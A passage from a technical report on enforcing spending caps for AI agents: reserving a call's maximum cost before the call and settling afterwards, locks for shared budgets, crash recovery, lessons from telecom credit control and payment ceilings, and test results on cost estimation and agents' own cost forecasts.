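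All the agents have to share one allowance. If each of 200 agents gets its own $1, the company has allowed $200. Microsoft made a similar mistake in an early version of TokenOps, where two agents were meant to share a $2 cap but each counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4. Docker avoids this because agents that use the same named budget draw on one total. A developer could set up something like an allowance in Docker by giving the agents that use unpriced models a named budget with a small token cap. But when that budget runs out, Docker stops the whole run, including agents whose models have prices.

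The allowance should also refill only when the real charges arrive. If it refills every morning regardless, the agents can spend an unknown amount every day, and nobody has a reason to find the missing price.

### Which rule fits which action

A company can use several of these rules in the same gate. If an action has a firm maximum cost, the gate can often avoid the choice by reserving that maximum before the work starts. Otherwise, the best rule depends mainly on the size of the possible loss and on what a refusal would interrupt:

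| Rule | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A mistake could cost more than the company can afford, no other limit applies, and the work can wait | An error that names the missing figure, and someone who can supply it |
| Allow with a warning | An independent limit keeps the worst case small, or the model is probably free | A cap on tokens or calls, and someone who reads the warning |
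| Fill in a default | The gate can enforce the default, or the default is higher than any plausible cost | A mark in the record showing that the figure is assumed |
| Grant a small allowance | The first few charges will soon reveal the cost of the rest | One limit shared by all agents, which refills only when real charges arrive |
| Ask a person | The action is rare and expensive | A refusal if nobody answers |
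| Always allow | The action only stops spending, such as shutting down a machine | A fixed list of such actions |

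## How can a gate admit work whose final cost is not yet known?

A gate can admit a call of unknown cost if it reserves the most the call can cost and settles the actual charge afterwards. Hotels do something similar when they place a hold on a guest's card. If no charge exceeds its reservation, total spending can't exceed the cap.

### Reserving, calling and settling

In pseudocode, the procedure looks like this:

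```
# before the call
price = price_for(model)                 # refuse if there is no price
maximum = most_input_tokens * price.input
        + reply_limit * price.output

with lock(budget):                       # one agent at a time
    if settled + reserved + maximum <= cap:
        reserved = reserved + maximum
        save(call_id, maximum, "open")
    else:
        refuse()

# the call
result = send(request)

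# after the call
if result.has_usage_report:
    charge = cost(result.usage)
elif result.proves_it_never_started:
    charge = 0
else:
    charge = maximum

with lock(budget):
    reserved = reserved - maximum
    settled = settled + charge
    save(call_id, charge, "settled")
```

The lock makes the check and the reservation a single step, so a second agent can't read the totals in between. The gate releases the lock before it sends the request, so several calls can run in parallel. It also saves the open reservation before sending the request, because that entry may be the only record of the pending charge if the program crashes during the call.

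For example, an agent may want to send at most 50,000 input tokens to Opus 5.5 and limit the reply to 10,000. The input costs at most $0.20 and the reply at most $0.20, so the gate reserves $0.40. The call can then end in three ways:

| What the gate learns | Charge | Returned to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The usage report shows 50,000 input tokens and a reply of 2,000 | $0.24 | $0.16 |
| The connection never opened, so the provider received nothing | $0.00 | $0.40 |
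| The call timed out | $0.40 | $0.00 |

If the provider later reports that the timed-out call cost $0.24, the gate can correct the charge and return the other $0.16.

The maximum has to use the highest rate that could apply. Some providers charge more for long requests or for writing text to a cache, and a reservation at the basic rate would then be too small.

### Why the total stays within the cap

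The sum of settled charges and open reservations starts at zero and never exceeds the cap. The gate adds a reservation only if the sum stays at or below the cap. Settlement replaces a reservation with a charge that is no larger, so it can't raise the sum. When the last call settles, no reservations are left, and the sum is what the agents spent.

Khan proves this for a gate written in the programming language Rust and states the result as:

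total charges ≤ total reservations ≤ cap

A gate that returns unused money can reserve it again, so the original reservations can add up to more than the cap. In one of Khan's tests, 22 calls cost a total of $0.0404 under a $0.05 cap. The gate reserved 5.64 times the actual cost on average, so the original reservations came to about $0.23. The inequality therefore holds only if its middle term counts what is left of each reservation after the refund.

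As long as the gate records the true charge when a call exceeds its reservation, spending can't exceed the budget by more than the total excess on the calls that were open when the gate last admitted one. If an agent works alone and its last call costs $0.50 against a reservation of $0.40, the overshoot is at most $0.10. If 200 agents have such calls open at once, it could reach $20.

Khan's proof makes four assumptions about the estimator and the provider, plus a technical one about the largest number the program can store:

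| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate covers all the input the provider bills | The provider adds text to the request or changes how it counts tokens | The reservation is too small |
| The reply stays within its limit | The provider bills hidden reasoning that the limit doesn't cover | One call can cost many times its reservation |
| The usage report is at least as high as the real charge | A cancelled answer leaves part of the usage out | The gate returns money that the agent has already spent |
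| Prices don't change | The provider raises a price during the run | Reservations and recorded charges are both too low |

The input estimate can fail on ordinary requests. Khan's estimator for Anthropic's models doubles a count based on text length. The worst case in the tests, a request with nested tool descriptions, needed 1.88 times that count, which left a margin of only about 6%. A Python simulation of the gate used a cruder estimate and spent 168% of its cap with one provider and 153% with another.

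Hidden reasoning can produce much larger errors. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and, for models that reason this way, treats reservations as a backup to the provider's own limit on reasoning. But some providers' reply limits do include the reasoning, and the assumption holds for those. A company has to check what the limit covers for each model it uses.

When a provider reports too little usage, the gate returns too much money after every call. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported a fifth of the true usage. Every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. The formula from the discussion of false zeros would predict an overshoot of 400%. The simulated overshoot was presumably smaller because the gate had to fit a whole reservation into the remaining budget. On average, the gate stopped when recorded spending had reached only about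 48% of the cap, which suggests that a single reservation was about half the budget. With small calls, the overshoot would be closer to 400%.

Checking the record against the true bill after every third call cut the share of sessions that overshot to 59% and the average overshoot to 23%. In practice, this would require an up-to-date bill every three calls, but AWS's billing data can be half a day old. A gate can avoid relying on usage reports by treating each reservation as the final charge and never returning the unused part. That keeps the guarantee, but reservations may use up the budget when the agent has actually spent only a fraction of it.

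### How reservations did in Khan's tests

In Khan's retry-loop test, only the gate that reserved budget before each call stayed within the two-cent cap. The five alternatives exceeded it in all 30 runs. Three were the step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two were a small program that adds up costs after each call and LiteLLM's budget, which also checks afterwards. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 on a task that reproduces a reported failure in LangGraph.

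Khan repeated the test with a cap of about half a cent and three other models, ten runs for each combination. Average spending as a share of the cap was:

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 steps | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
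| LiteLLM budget | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

With CrewAI's five-step limit, GPT-4o mini stayed under the cap, but Claude Haiku 4.5 cost almost 14 times the cap. A step limit tuned on one model therefore gives little protection after a switch to another. The two cost checks overshot by less because each allowed no further calls after the one that crossed the cap.

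Haiku's result was 0% because the reservation gate refused the first call. That call's estimated maximum cost was larger than the whole budget, so the agent did nothing. A gate that refuses every call never overshoots, so a fair test also has to measure how much work gets done.

In a test with a more realistic cap, Khan added the gate to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The gate admitted 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused 18. All 40 would have cost a projected $0.073. The remaining $0.0096 could have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of $0.0018, but a typical reservation was just over a cent, so the next one didn't fit. How large a reservation should be is a separate problem, but in this run the reservation size left about a fifth of the budget unused.

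### Several agents under one cap

Khan also had three agents make one call each at the same time under a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The gate estimated 31 units per call, and each call actually cost 23. Khan ran each of these designs 30 times:

| Design | Cap | Calls admitted | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
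| Budget split into 20 per agent | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split into 33 per agent | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The counter without a lock checked the total before each call and added the cost afterwards. All three agents read a total of zero, calculated that 31 units would fit, and went ahead. Together they exceeded the cap by nine units in every run. Code like this can look correct because it checks before each call, and it would work for a single agent.

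The error also depends on the cap. With a cap of 69 or 100 units, the same counter stayed within its limit because all three calls fit. A developer who tests with a high cap would see no problem until someone lowered it or added a fourth agent.

The lock prevented the overshoot but left 37 units unspent. Two reservations of 31 units exceed the limit of 60, so the gate admitted one agent and permanently refused the other two. If a refused agent had waited for the first call to settle, its reservation would have fit, and the two calls would have used 46 units in total. But if the open reservation belongs to a parent agent that is itself waiting for the queued helper, neither can continue. A gate that queues requests needs a time limit on the wait.

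Splitting the budget wasted even more. Each agent had 20 units, but a single call had to reserve 31, so no agent could start, even though the total would easily have covered one call. The same design worked with 100 units. A shared budget leaves less money unused, but a busy agent can take most of it. When four agents shared five cents in the Rig test, they made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls.

As in the retry-loop test, the 30 runs of each design were nearly identical, because Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0. The explanation for the overshoot is arithmetic (3 × 23 = 69), so it doesn't depend on statistics. For the broader claim that reservations hold when costs vary, Khan relies on a separate test of 160 runs at four temperatures, which had no overshoots and no wrongful refusals. If the runs were divided equally, 120 of them used a temperature above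 0. Even 120 runs without an overshoot don't rule out an overshoot rate of up to about 2.5%.

Khan found no advantage for the Rust version when only one agent was working. A four-line Python counter with the same estimator also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. With several agents, a Python counter with a correct lock prevented overshoots as well as Rust did. Rust catches the programmer's mistake earlier, because its compiler won't let two parts of a program own the same value. When Khan rewrote the faulty shared counter with this kind of budget, the program wouldn't compile. A team working in Python can get the same protection for its spending, but it has to remember to use the lock everywhere. Khan's version covers only one running program, so agents on several servers would need a shared service that hands out reservations.

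### When the gate can't tell whether a call ran

A crash can leave a reservation open with nothing to settle it. Zhang's Agent libOS handles this by recording the intended action before taking it, in the same database transaction that reserves the maximum usage. It then checks again that the action is still allowed, sends the request, classifies the result as committed, failed or unknown, and settles the reservation.

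After a restart, the system uses these records to decide how to settle each reservation. If there is no record of an intended action, the system never sent the request. If there is a record, it releases the reservation only if it can prove that sending had not begun. Otherwise, it marks the outcome as unknown and charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. It does not automatically resend the request.

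If an agent crashes after ordering a $60 train ticket, this leaves $60 charged to the budget, even if the sale failed. Releasing the money would be worse, because if the sale had gone through, the agent could spend the same $60 again before the bill arrived.

The rule can use up a budget quickly when many calls time out. If ten calls time out and each had reserved $0.40, the record shows $4.00 of spending, though the provider may have charged nothing. Khan's gate is more prone to this problem because every failed call forfeits its reservation. Zhang lets a developer install a function that looks up the provider's receipt and uses it to settle the action, if the provider supports this. The lookup needs a stable identifier for the request, so the system has to create one before sending the request.

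Settlement can also fail, for example when an agent's purchase goes through just before the database stops accepting updates. Zhang points out that an accounting error can't undo the purchase. Agent libOS therefore records the outcome first and leaves the reservation open until it can finish the accounting, which makes the remaining budget look smaller than it is in the meantime.

Agent libOS counts each charge against the agent that made it and every agent above it, so a parent can't escape its limit by handing work to helpers. However, its counts can differ from what the provider bills. For each model call, the system reserves one call and a maximum number of tokens, and it counts any automatic retries as part of that one call. If the provider charges for three attempts, the counter still shows one. A gate for money would have to reserve enough for every attempt, or $1.20 for up to three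 attempts at $0.40 each.

### How phone networks grant credit in portions

A phone call has no maximum cost when it starts, because nobody knows how long it will last. Operators with prepaid customers solved this by reserving credit for one part of the call at a time. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019), also known as RFC 8506, sets out the current rules for messages between the equipment that delivers a service and the server that manages the customer's credit.

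The equipment requests credit before the service begins. The server works out the price, reserves money from the customer's account and replies with a quota, such as a number of minutes or megabytes. When the quota is used up or expires, the equipment reports the amount used. The server deducts the cost and may grant another quota. At the end of the session, it returns any unused money to the account.

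At $0.10 a minute, a server might reserve $1.00 at a time, enough for ten minutes, so the operator would not have to guess how long a call would last. A 23-minute call would need three of these quotas. The customer would pay $2.30, and the server would return the remaining $0.70 from the last quota.

The same approach suits an agent whose job has no firm maximum. A gate could give an agent $2 at a time for a market study and require a report of actual spending before each new grant. This works only if something can stop the job when the grant runs out. A phone network can cut off a call, but an agent that has started a cloud machine needs a way to shut it down. Even in phone networks, Bertz notes, reported use may exceed the quota.

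The server can also mark a quota as the last one. When the customer has used it up, the equipment ends the service, redirects the customer to a page to add money, or restricts access to certain destinations. With a similar warning, an agent could save its work and release its machines while it can still pay for the calls needed to do so.

The server uses different replies for services it can't price and services that are free. If it lacks information it needs to set a price, or doesn't support the type of service, it must return the error `DIAMETER_RATING_FAILED` and identify the fields that caused the problem. The equipment must not send similar requests again. If the service is free, the server can reply that credit control doesn't apply. A budget gate could refuse unpriced models in the same way, but it should lift the refusal once someone enters the price.

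Bertz also deals with price changes, which Khan's proof assumes won't happen. If a higher price is due to take effect soon, the server should size the quota as if the customer will use all of it at the new price. For instance, if data costs $0.10 a megabyte now and $0.20 from six o'clock, a reservation of $2.00 should buy ten megabytes rather than twenty. This protects against announced increases, but not against price changes that a provider makes without notice.

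When a customer uses several services at once, separate reservations can tie up the account balance in small amounts, as splitting the budget did in Khan's test. The server can therefore combine the quotas into a pool. It multiplies each service's usage by a number that reflects its price, and the pool runs out when the weighted total reaches its limit. Bertz gives the example of two services that cost $1.00 and $0.50 a megabyte, with multipliers of 10 and 5. If the server grants three megabytes of the more expensive service and four of the cheaper one, the pool holds 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 50 units. The customer can instead use the whole pool on five megabytes of the more expensive service, which costs the same $5.00. Agents that use several models could share a budget this way, with token prices as the multipliers.

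### What phone networks do when the credit server doesn't answer

The standard leaves the choice between failing open and failing closed to a setting with three values:

| Setting | If the credit server can't be reached |
|---|---|
| `TERMINATE` (the default) | End the service |
| `RETRY_AND_TERMINATE` | Try another server, and end the service if that fails too |
| `CONTINUE` | Try another server, and keep the service going even if that fails |

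A value sent by the credit server overrides the one stored on the equipment. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to let the budget's owner choose the rule and prevent the agent's own settings from overriding it.

Despite its name, `RETRY_AND_TERMINATE` allows some use that nobody has approved. The equipment waits about ten seconds for an answer, then lets the service start or continue while it waits for a late reply. In Bertz's example, the request times out after 120 seconds. The extra time costs little for a phone call. But the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending at least $830 a minute, so the remaining 110 seconds would have cost about $1,500.

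An operator that chooses `CONTINUE` can require that a separate accounting server still be able to record the usage. Customers then stay connected while the credit server is down, and the operator can charge them later. Similarly, a budget gate could admit calls during a fault only while it can save their token counts. The company would have a record of those calls, but it would still need a limit on them.

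For one-off charges, such as a ringtone, the default is more generous. If the equipment can't tell whether the server has taken the money, it should deliver the service, store the request and resend it later, marked as a possible duplicate. A customer who has already paid then still gets the ringtone, but the operator may never get paid, because the account may be empty by the time the request is resent.

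The rules also favour the customer when the credit server detects a failure: it ends the session and returns the reserved units, even though the customer may have used some of them. Zhang's rule would charge the full reservation. The difference makes sense because a phone operator that undercharges mostly loses revenue for the use of its own network, while a company running agents still owes the model provider, and a budget gate that copied the phone rule would record that possible charge as zero.

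A server can also check a customer's balance without reserving anything. Bertz warns that the money may be gone by the time the charge arrives, which is how the three agents in Khan's test overspent.

### Payments with a ceiling

In some newer payment systems, the seller agrees to a maximum charge before work begins, so the buyer doesn't have to estimate one. For example, x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests, mostly with digital currencies. Its "exact" scheme charges a fixed price. Under its "upto" scheme, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual usage.

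In an example from the developer guide for Base, a blockchain network, the buyer authorises up to $0.10, the work turns out to cost $0.04, and the seller collects $0.04. The seller must verify the authorisation before returning any output it wants to charge for. According to Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*, part of the documentation for its programming tools, the final amount can't exceed the authorised maximum, and the tools support the "upto" scheme only on blockchains compatible with Ethereum. The tools still use the "exact" scheme by default.

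A ceiling of this kind removes most of Khan's assumptions for the purchase it covers. The buyer doesn't need to count tokens, know the price of each one or trust the seller to respect a limit on the reply, because the payment can't exceed $0.10. The buyer still relies on the seller to report usage honestly below that amount, since a seller could charge $0.10 for four cents' worth of work and stay within the ceiling.

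The scheme also doesn't specify what a failed request costs. Base advises sellers to define, before they offer a service, how they will charge for failures, timeouts and partial work. Until the buyer knows the outcome, it is safest to assume that the seller will collect the full amount.

Each authorisation covers a single request, so the buyer still needs a gate to add them up. An agent that signs 50 authorisations of $0.10 could owe $5.00, even if the usual charge is $0.04. For frequent small payments, x402 offers a "batch-settlement" scheme. On Ethereum-compatible networks, the buyer first deposits money in escrow, then signs a voucher with each request stating the total the seller may claim so far. The seller can check each signature with little computation and collect many charges at once. Each request still has its own ceiling, and the deposit works like a reservation for the whole series.

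Ethereum itself goes further and measures the cost while a program runs. Users pay to run programs in units called gas, and Ethereum's rules fix in advance how much gas each basic operation uses. The user sets a gas limit and the highest price to pay per unit. Before each operation, the network subtracts the gas it needs from the remaining limit, and stops the program if too little is left. The user gets back any unused gas but still pays for a program that runs out partway.

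The sender may not know how many operations a program will need, but the cost of each one is known before the network performs it, so the network can always stop before exceeding the limit. Khan contrasts this with language models, where the provider determines the charge after the call, using its own token count and price list. The nearest equivalent to a gas limit is the provider's limit on reply length, which stops the model at a fixed number of tokens.

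## How much should be set aside when there is no firm maximum?

A gate that reserves too little can let spending pass the cap, while one that reserves too much refuses work that the budget could have paid for. When a call has a firm maximum, the gate can reserve that amount, though some of it may go unused. A job without a firm maximum needs an estimate, and the right estimate depends on how much worse it is to overspend than to leave money unused.

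### The price of caution

Khan compared reservations with actual costs across 5,190 calls. The default estimator works from the length of the text and adds a fixed safety margin. An adaptive version reserves less, and a third method asks the provider to count the tokens before the call:

| Estimator | Reservation compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Text length with a fixed margin | 6.20 times on average, 2.51 times at the median | None |
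| Adaptive | 2.11 times at the median | None |
| Token count from the provider | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The default's average is far above its median, so a minority of calls must have had very large reservations. Because Khan gives no average for the adaptive version, it is hard to tell whether that version avoids very large reservations or only reduces ordinary ones.

A larger safety margin leaves more of the reserved money unused. In 75 runs of one retry task, Khan varied the margin from none to three times the estimate. No run overshot at any setting, but the share of reserved money that the calls used fell from 60% to 30% as the margin grew. This task didn't need a margin, but the worst request in the other tests needed almost double the basic count.

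Asking the provider for a count is accurate, but it would add 47 to 87 seconds to an agent's run of 50 calls. It also removes only the uncertainty about the input. In the previous section's example, the input estimate was exact, but the gate still reserved $0.40, which was 1.67 times the call's actual cost of $0.24, because the reply used only 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens allowed. The ratio of 1.0 to 1.1 therefore can't hold for calls whose replies are usually much shorter than their limit.

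How much the excess matters depends on how long the gate holds it. Khan calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve $3,000 a day. But if each session lasts ten minutes and the sessions are spread evenly over the day, only about seven are open at once, with about $21 reserved in total. The excess becomes a problem when many agents work at the same time, when settlement is slow, or when the budget is small.

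### Why a very small budget blocks legitimate work

Suppose each call costs $0.10 but the gate has to reserve $0.40 for it, and the agent makes one call at a time:

| Cap | Calls admitted | Money spent | Share of the cap used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 0 | $0.00 | 0% |
| $0.50 | 2 | $0.20 | 40% |
| $1.00 | 7 | $0.70 | 70% |
| $10.00 | 97 | $9.70 | 97% |

The $0.30 budget could have paid for three calls, but the gate blocks all of them. The unused amount is always less than one reservation, so it barely matters with a $10 cap.

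In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when setting token caps for their experiments. They first planned to base the caps on percentiles of past use, but under the middle cap, seven of eleven trial tasks couldn't make a first call. They switched to multiples of the tokens used in one attempt, and still had to raise one cap from 766 to 1,000 tokens because 24 of 164 tasks couldn't start. A company can avoid this by checking that every cap is at least several times the largest single reservation.

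A gate can also shrink the reservation by lowering the limit on output tokens. If $0.25 is left and the input costs $0.20, the remaining $0.05 pays for 2,500 output tokens on Opus 5.5, so the gate can set the limit to 2,500 and admit the call. But a model that reasons before it answers may reach a low limit, and use up the money, before it produces an answer.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Providers bill hidden reasoning at the output price. Khan's warning that reply limits don't cover it concerns OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and Google's Gemini models. If the warning were right, calls to these models would have no firm maximum, but current documentation from all three companies contradicts it:

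| Provider | Firm limit that includes the reasoning | Settings that only guide the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens` | Reasoning effort |
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | Effort, and a thinking budget in an older mode |
| Google | `max_output_tokens` | Thinking level, and a thinking budget on older models |

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a limit on reasoning and final output combined. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls `max_tokens` a hard cap on both, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a hard cutoff that includes reasoning.

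The documentation also contradicts Khan's advice to use reservations only as a backup to the providers' reasoning settings. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the thinking budget a target rather than a strict cap, and Google warns that a model may go over its budget. A gate should therefore base its reservation on the output limit and use the effort setting to lower the typical cost. The OpenAI and Google guides use GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 in their examples, so a company using a newer model should check that the same limit applies.

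In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a post on Google's forum, NeonByteNomad shared the usage data for a call to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model used its whole allowance of 65,535 tokens on reasoning, and the limit stopped it before it produced an answer. At $20 per million output tokens, such a call would cost $1.31 plus the cost of the input.

Budget controls can therefore still reserve money for reasoning, but the reservations will be large. OpenAI advises developers to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using reasoning models. At $20 per million tokens, that reserves $0.50. If the call then uses 1,500 tokens, the output costs $0.03. The reservation is about 17 times that amount, which is within the range of 12 to 40 times that Khan observed with extended thinking. To save money without cutting answers short, Google recommends a lower thinking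 level instead of a small output limit.

The limit also applies to one request at a time. Anthropic points out that each request in a tool-use loop has its own `max_tokens`. Twenty requests with a limit of 10,000 tokens each could produce $4.00 of output on Opus 5.5. If nothing limits the number of requests, the job has no maximum, even though each request does.

### The quantile rule

A gate can reserve money for an open-ended job one call at a time, but other agents may use up the budget before the job finishes. To prevent that, the company has to set money aside for the whole job in advance.

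Suppose each dollar by which the job exceeds its reservation does harm worth *a*, and each reserved dollar that the job doesn't use does harm worth *b*, because other work has to wait for it. Let F(r) be the probability that the job costs no more than the reservation r. Adding one more dollar to the reservation has two effects:

- If the job wouldn't have needed it, the dollar sits idle. The expected harm is b × F(r).
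- If the job would have exceeded the reservation, the dollar prevents a dollar of overrun. The expected saving is a × (1 − F(r)).

It pays to keep adding dollars until the two are equal:

b × F(r) = a × (1 − F(r))

F(r) = a / (a + b)

If a is the harm from a dollar of overrun and b is the harm from an idle dollar, the best reservation is the a/(a + b) quantile of the cost distribution, meaning the amount that this share of similar jobs don't exceed. If a dollar of overrun is nine times as harmful as an idle dollar, the company should reserve the 90th percentile. At that point, reserving one more dollar for each of ten similar jobs would leave nine dollars idle and prevent one dollar of overrun, so the added harm would equal the harm prevented. If the two harms were equal, the company should reserve the median. Operations researchers use the same calculation to decide how many newspapers a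 shop should order before it knows how many it will sell.

If repeated runs of a coding task have log-normal costs with the typical spread of 1.34 mentioned earlier, a task with a median cost of $1.00 has a 90th percentile of about $1.46 and a 99th of about $1.98. A company could use roughly the same multiple of the median for cheap and expensive tasks, since the spread is nearly proportional to the average cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that rewording the prompt had no measurable effect on the spread, and concludes that the only way to make spending more predictable is to spend less.

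### When the quantile rule fails

The rule doesn't guarantee that spending stays within a cap. With a = 9 and b = 1, one job in ten is expected to exceed its reservation, and the rule doesn't limit by how much. Across 20 independent jobs, the chance that at least one exceeds its reservation is 88%.

Cheap jobs can offset expensive ones if they share a budget. In the example above, 20 reservations of $1.46 add up to about $29, while the jobs cost about $21 in total on average. But this offers less protection if the jobs all become expensive for the same reason. For example, if the provider raised its prices by half, the average total would be about $31, more than the amount reserved.

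A cap that must never be exceeded amounts to treating a dollar of overrun as infinitely harmful. As *a* grows, a/(a + b) approaches 1, and the amount to reserve approaches the highest possible cost. The gate in the previous section reserves that amount for single calls. An open-ended job has no highest possible cost, so no finite reservation would be enough.

The gate can still enforce the cap by stopping the job when its reservation runs out. About one job in ten then stops unfinished, and *a* has to reflect the value of the lost work. That loss may be smaller than it seems. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs of a coding problem were no more accurate than moderately expensive ones, and that agents in expensive runs more often returned to view and edit the same files.

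A new tool has no cost history from which to estimate a percentile, and a short history gives only a rough estimate. If ten runs are alike in every relevant way, each is equally likely to be the most expensive, so the tenth has a 10% chance of costing more than all of the first nine. After n such runs, the chance that the next one will cost more than all of them is 1/(n + 1). A company therefore needs at least nine past runs before it can use their maximum as a 90th percentile, and at least 99 for a 99th.

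Old data can also stop applying when a company changes models. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a company that moves a program from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing its requests starts paying for reasoning tokens, because the newer model reasons by default. A reservation based on Sonnet 4.6's costs would be too low.

Heavy-tailed costs, where rare jobs cost far more than typical ones, cause a different problem. The action in the earlier expected-loss example costs $0.20 with a probability of 95% and $200 otherwise, so its 90th percentile is $0.20. With a = 9 and b = 1, reserving $0.20 has an expected harm of about $90, compared with about $190 for reserving $200, so the rule picks the smaller amount. The action then exceeds its reservation by $199.80 one time in twenty. The rule counts every dollar of that overrun as equally harmful, which is wrong for a company that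 could absorb $20 but not $200.

Agents' costs do seem to have heavy tails. Bai and colleagues observed a 30-fold difference between two runs of the same task, which would almost never happen if every task had the typical log-normal spread described above. They also found a long tail of expensive problems, which varied most from run to run.

### How well agents forecast their own costs

An agent's own forecast could help with a job that has no history. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate, during a task, how many more resources it will use. It covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, and four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, searches for information, software repairs, and managing a simulated warehouse. The first three used tokens or turns, while the agent's decisions in the warehouse used money, time and storage space.

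The researchers first recorded complete runs without telling the agent to stay within a budget. They then replayed each run up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say that it could no longer finish within the budget. The researchers could then check each answer against the rest of the recorded run. Asking during a replay also kept the cost of forecasting separate from the cost of the task.

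Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35. Lin and colleagues say in one place that this figure concerns the accuracy of the ranges, and in another that it concerns the ability to tell whether a task was feasible. It is also imprecise, because only 15 combinations of model and task had a success rate to compare. Still, individual results also suggest that the link is weak. On the search task, Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 76%, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

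On software repairs, even the most accurate model's ranges contained the true remaining cost only 44% of the time. All five models underestimated costs more often than they overestimated them on every kind of task, and weaker models gave more optimistic estimates. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The warnings were useful when the models gave them. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run at the model's first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. Stopping there would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

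Training helped much more with yes-or-no answers than with amounts. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly judged whether it could finish a puzzle 25.5% of the time, and training on example answers raised this to about 90%. The share of its estimated cost ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to only 47%, even after further training by trial and error. Trial and error alone failed because the model learned to call every task impossible or to give answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another, so a company may need to train a forecaster for each kind of work.

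These scores are somewhat too harsh for a budget gate, because Lin and colleagues penalise wide ranges and a gate needs only an upper end that costs rarely exceed. When they trained the small model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% of the ranges contained the true cost, though the midpoints were far off. A company could also correct the agent's optimism by recording how often costs exceed its upper figure, then raising later figures until costs exceed them only as often as the company is willing to accept.

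A simple projection may work just as well. If a warehouse run has spent $400 in four of its twelve turns, it is on course to spend $800 more. For money, this calculation was often as accurate as the models' forecasts. It requires knowing in advance how many turns the job will take, which is possible in the simulated warehouse but not in most software tasks.

Forecasts also cost money. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on the task itself, because they explored the code before answering. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task and were about as accurate as those of most other models.

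### What happens when an agent knows its budget

If telling an agent its budget made it more economical, a company could set aside less. Nabi and colleagues tested this in 5,835 runs in which open models repaired small programs. Their main comparison used 136 tasks, four runs of each per condition, and a cap of about two attempts. One group of capped runs received an irrelevant sentence of similar length, as a placebo:

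| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap without a message lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Telling the agent about the cap appeared to help by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but the placebo, an irrelevant sentence, helped by 7.2. Success was therefore 2.8 points lower with the stated budget than with the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points lower when the cap was about one attempt. A countdown of remaining tokens didn't help either.

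The size of the cap mattered more. On a second, smaller set of tasks, agents solved 63% with a cap of one attempt, 71% with two and 82% with four. Some of the loss may come from the reservations, because the gate ended a run whenever the next prompt plus 512 tokens for the reply no longer fit under the cap, even if a shorter reply would have been enough.

The main model had 30 billion parameters and the tasks were single functions, so a stronger agent on a long project might make better use of a stated budget. The placebo also included a statement that the task was part of an evaluation, which could have affected the model's behaviour. Still, the experiment gives a company no reason to reserve less when the prompt includes a budget.

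### Caps in other units

When a company can't estimate a job's cost in money, it can limit something it can measure. Every charge is a quantity multiplied by a price, so a cap on the quantity limits the money only if something also limits the price of each unit:

| Cap | What it leaves unbounded | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | The cost of each call | Limits on input and reply length, and a list of allowed models |
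| Tokens | The price per token, and charges for tools | A maximum price, and a separate limit for each paid tool |
| Working time | How fast the agent spends | Limits on parallel agents and calls per minute |
| Machine size | How many machines run, and for how long | A limit on their number and an automatic shutdown |

A cap on calls limits the main source of cost in coding work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that reducing the number of turns affects most of the spending, while trimming the input affects little. But a cap on calls alone is a poor substitute for a dollar cap, as the step limits in Khan's tests showed. If a company allows 50 calls on Opus 5.5 and also limits each to 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, each call costs at most $1.00 and the job at most $50, before any cache-writing surcharge.

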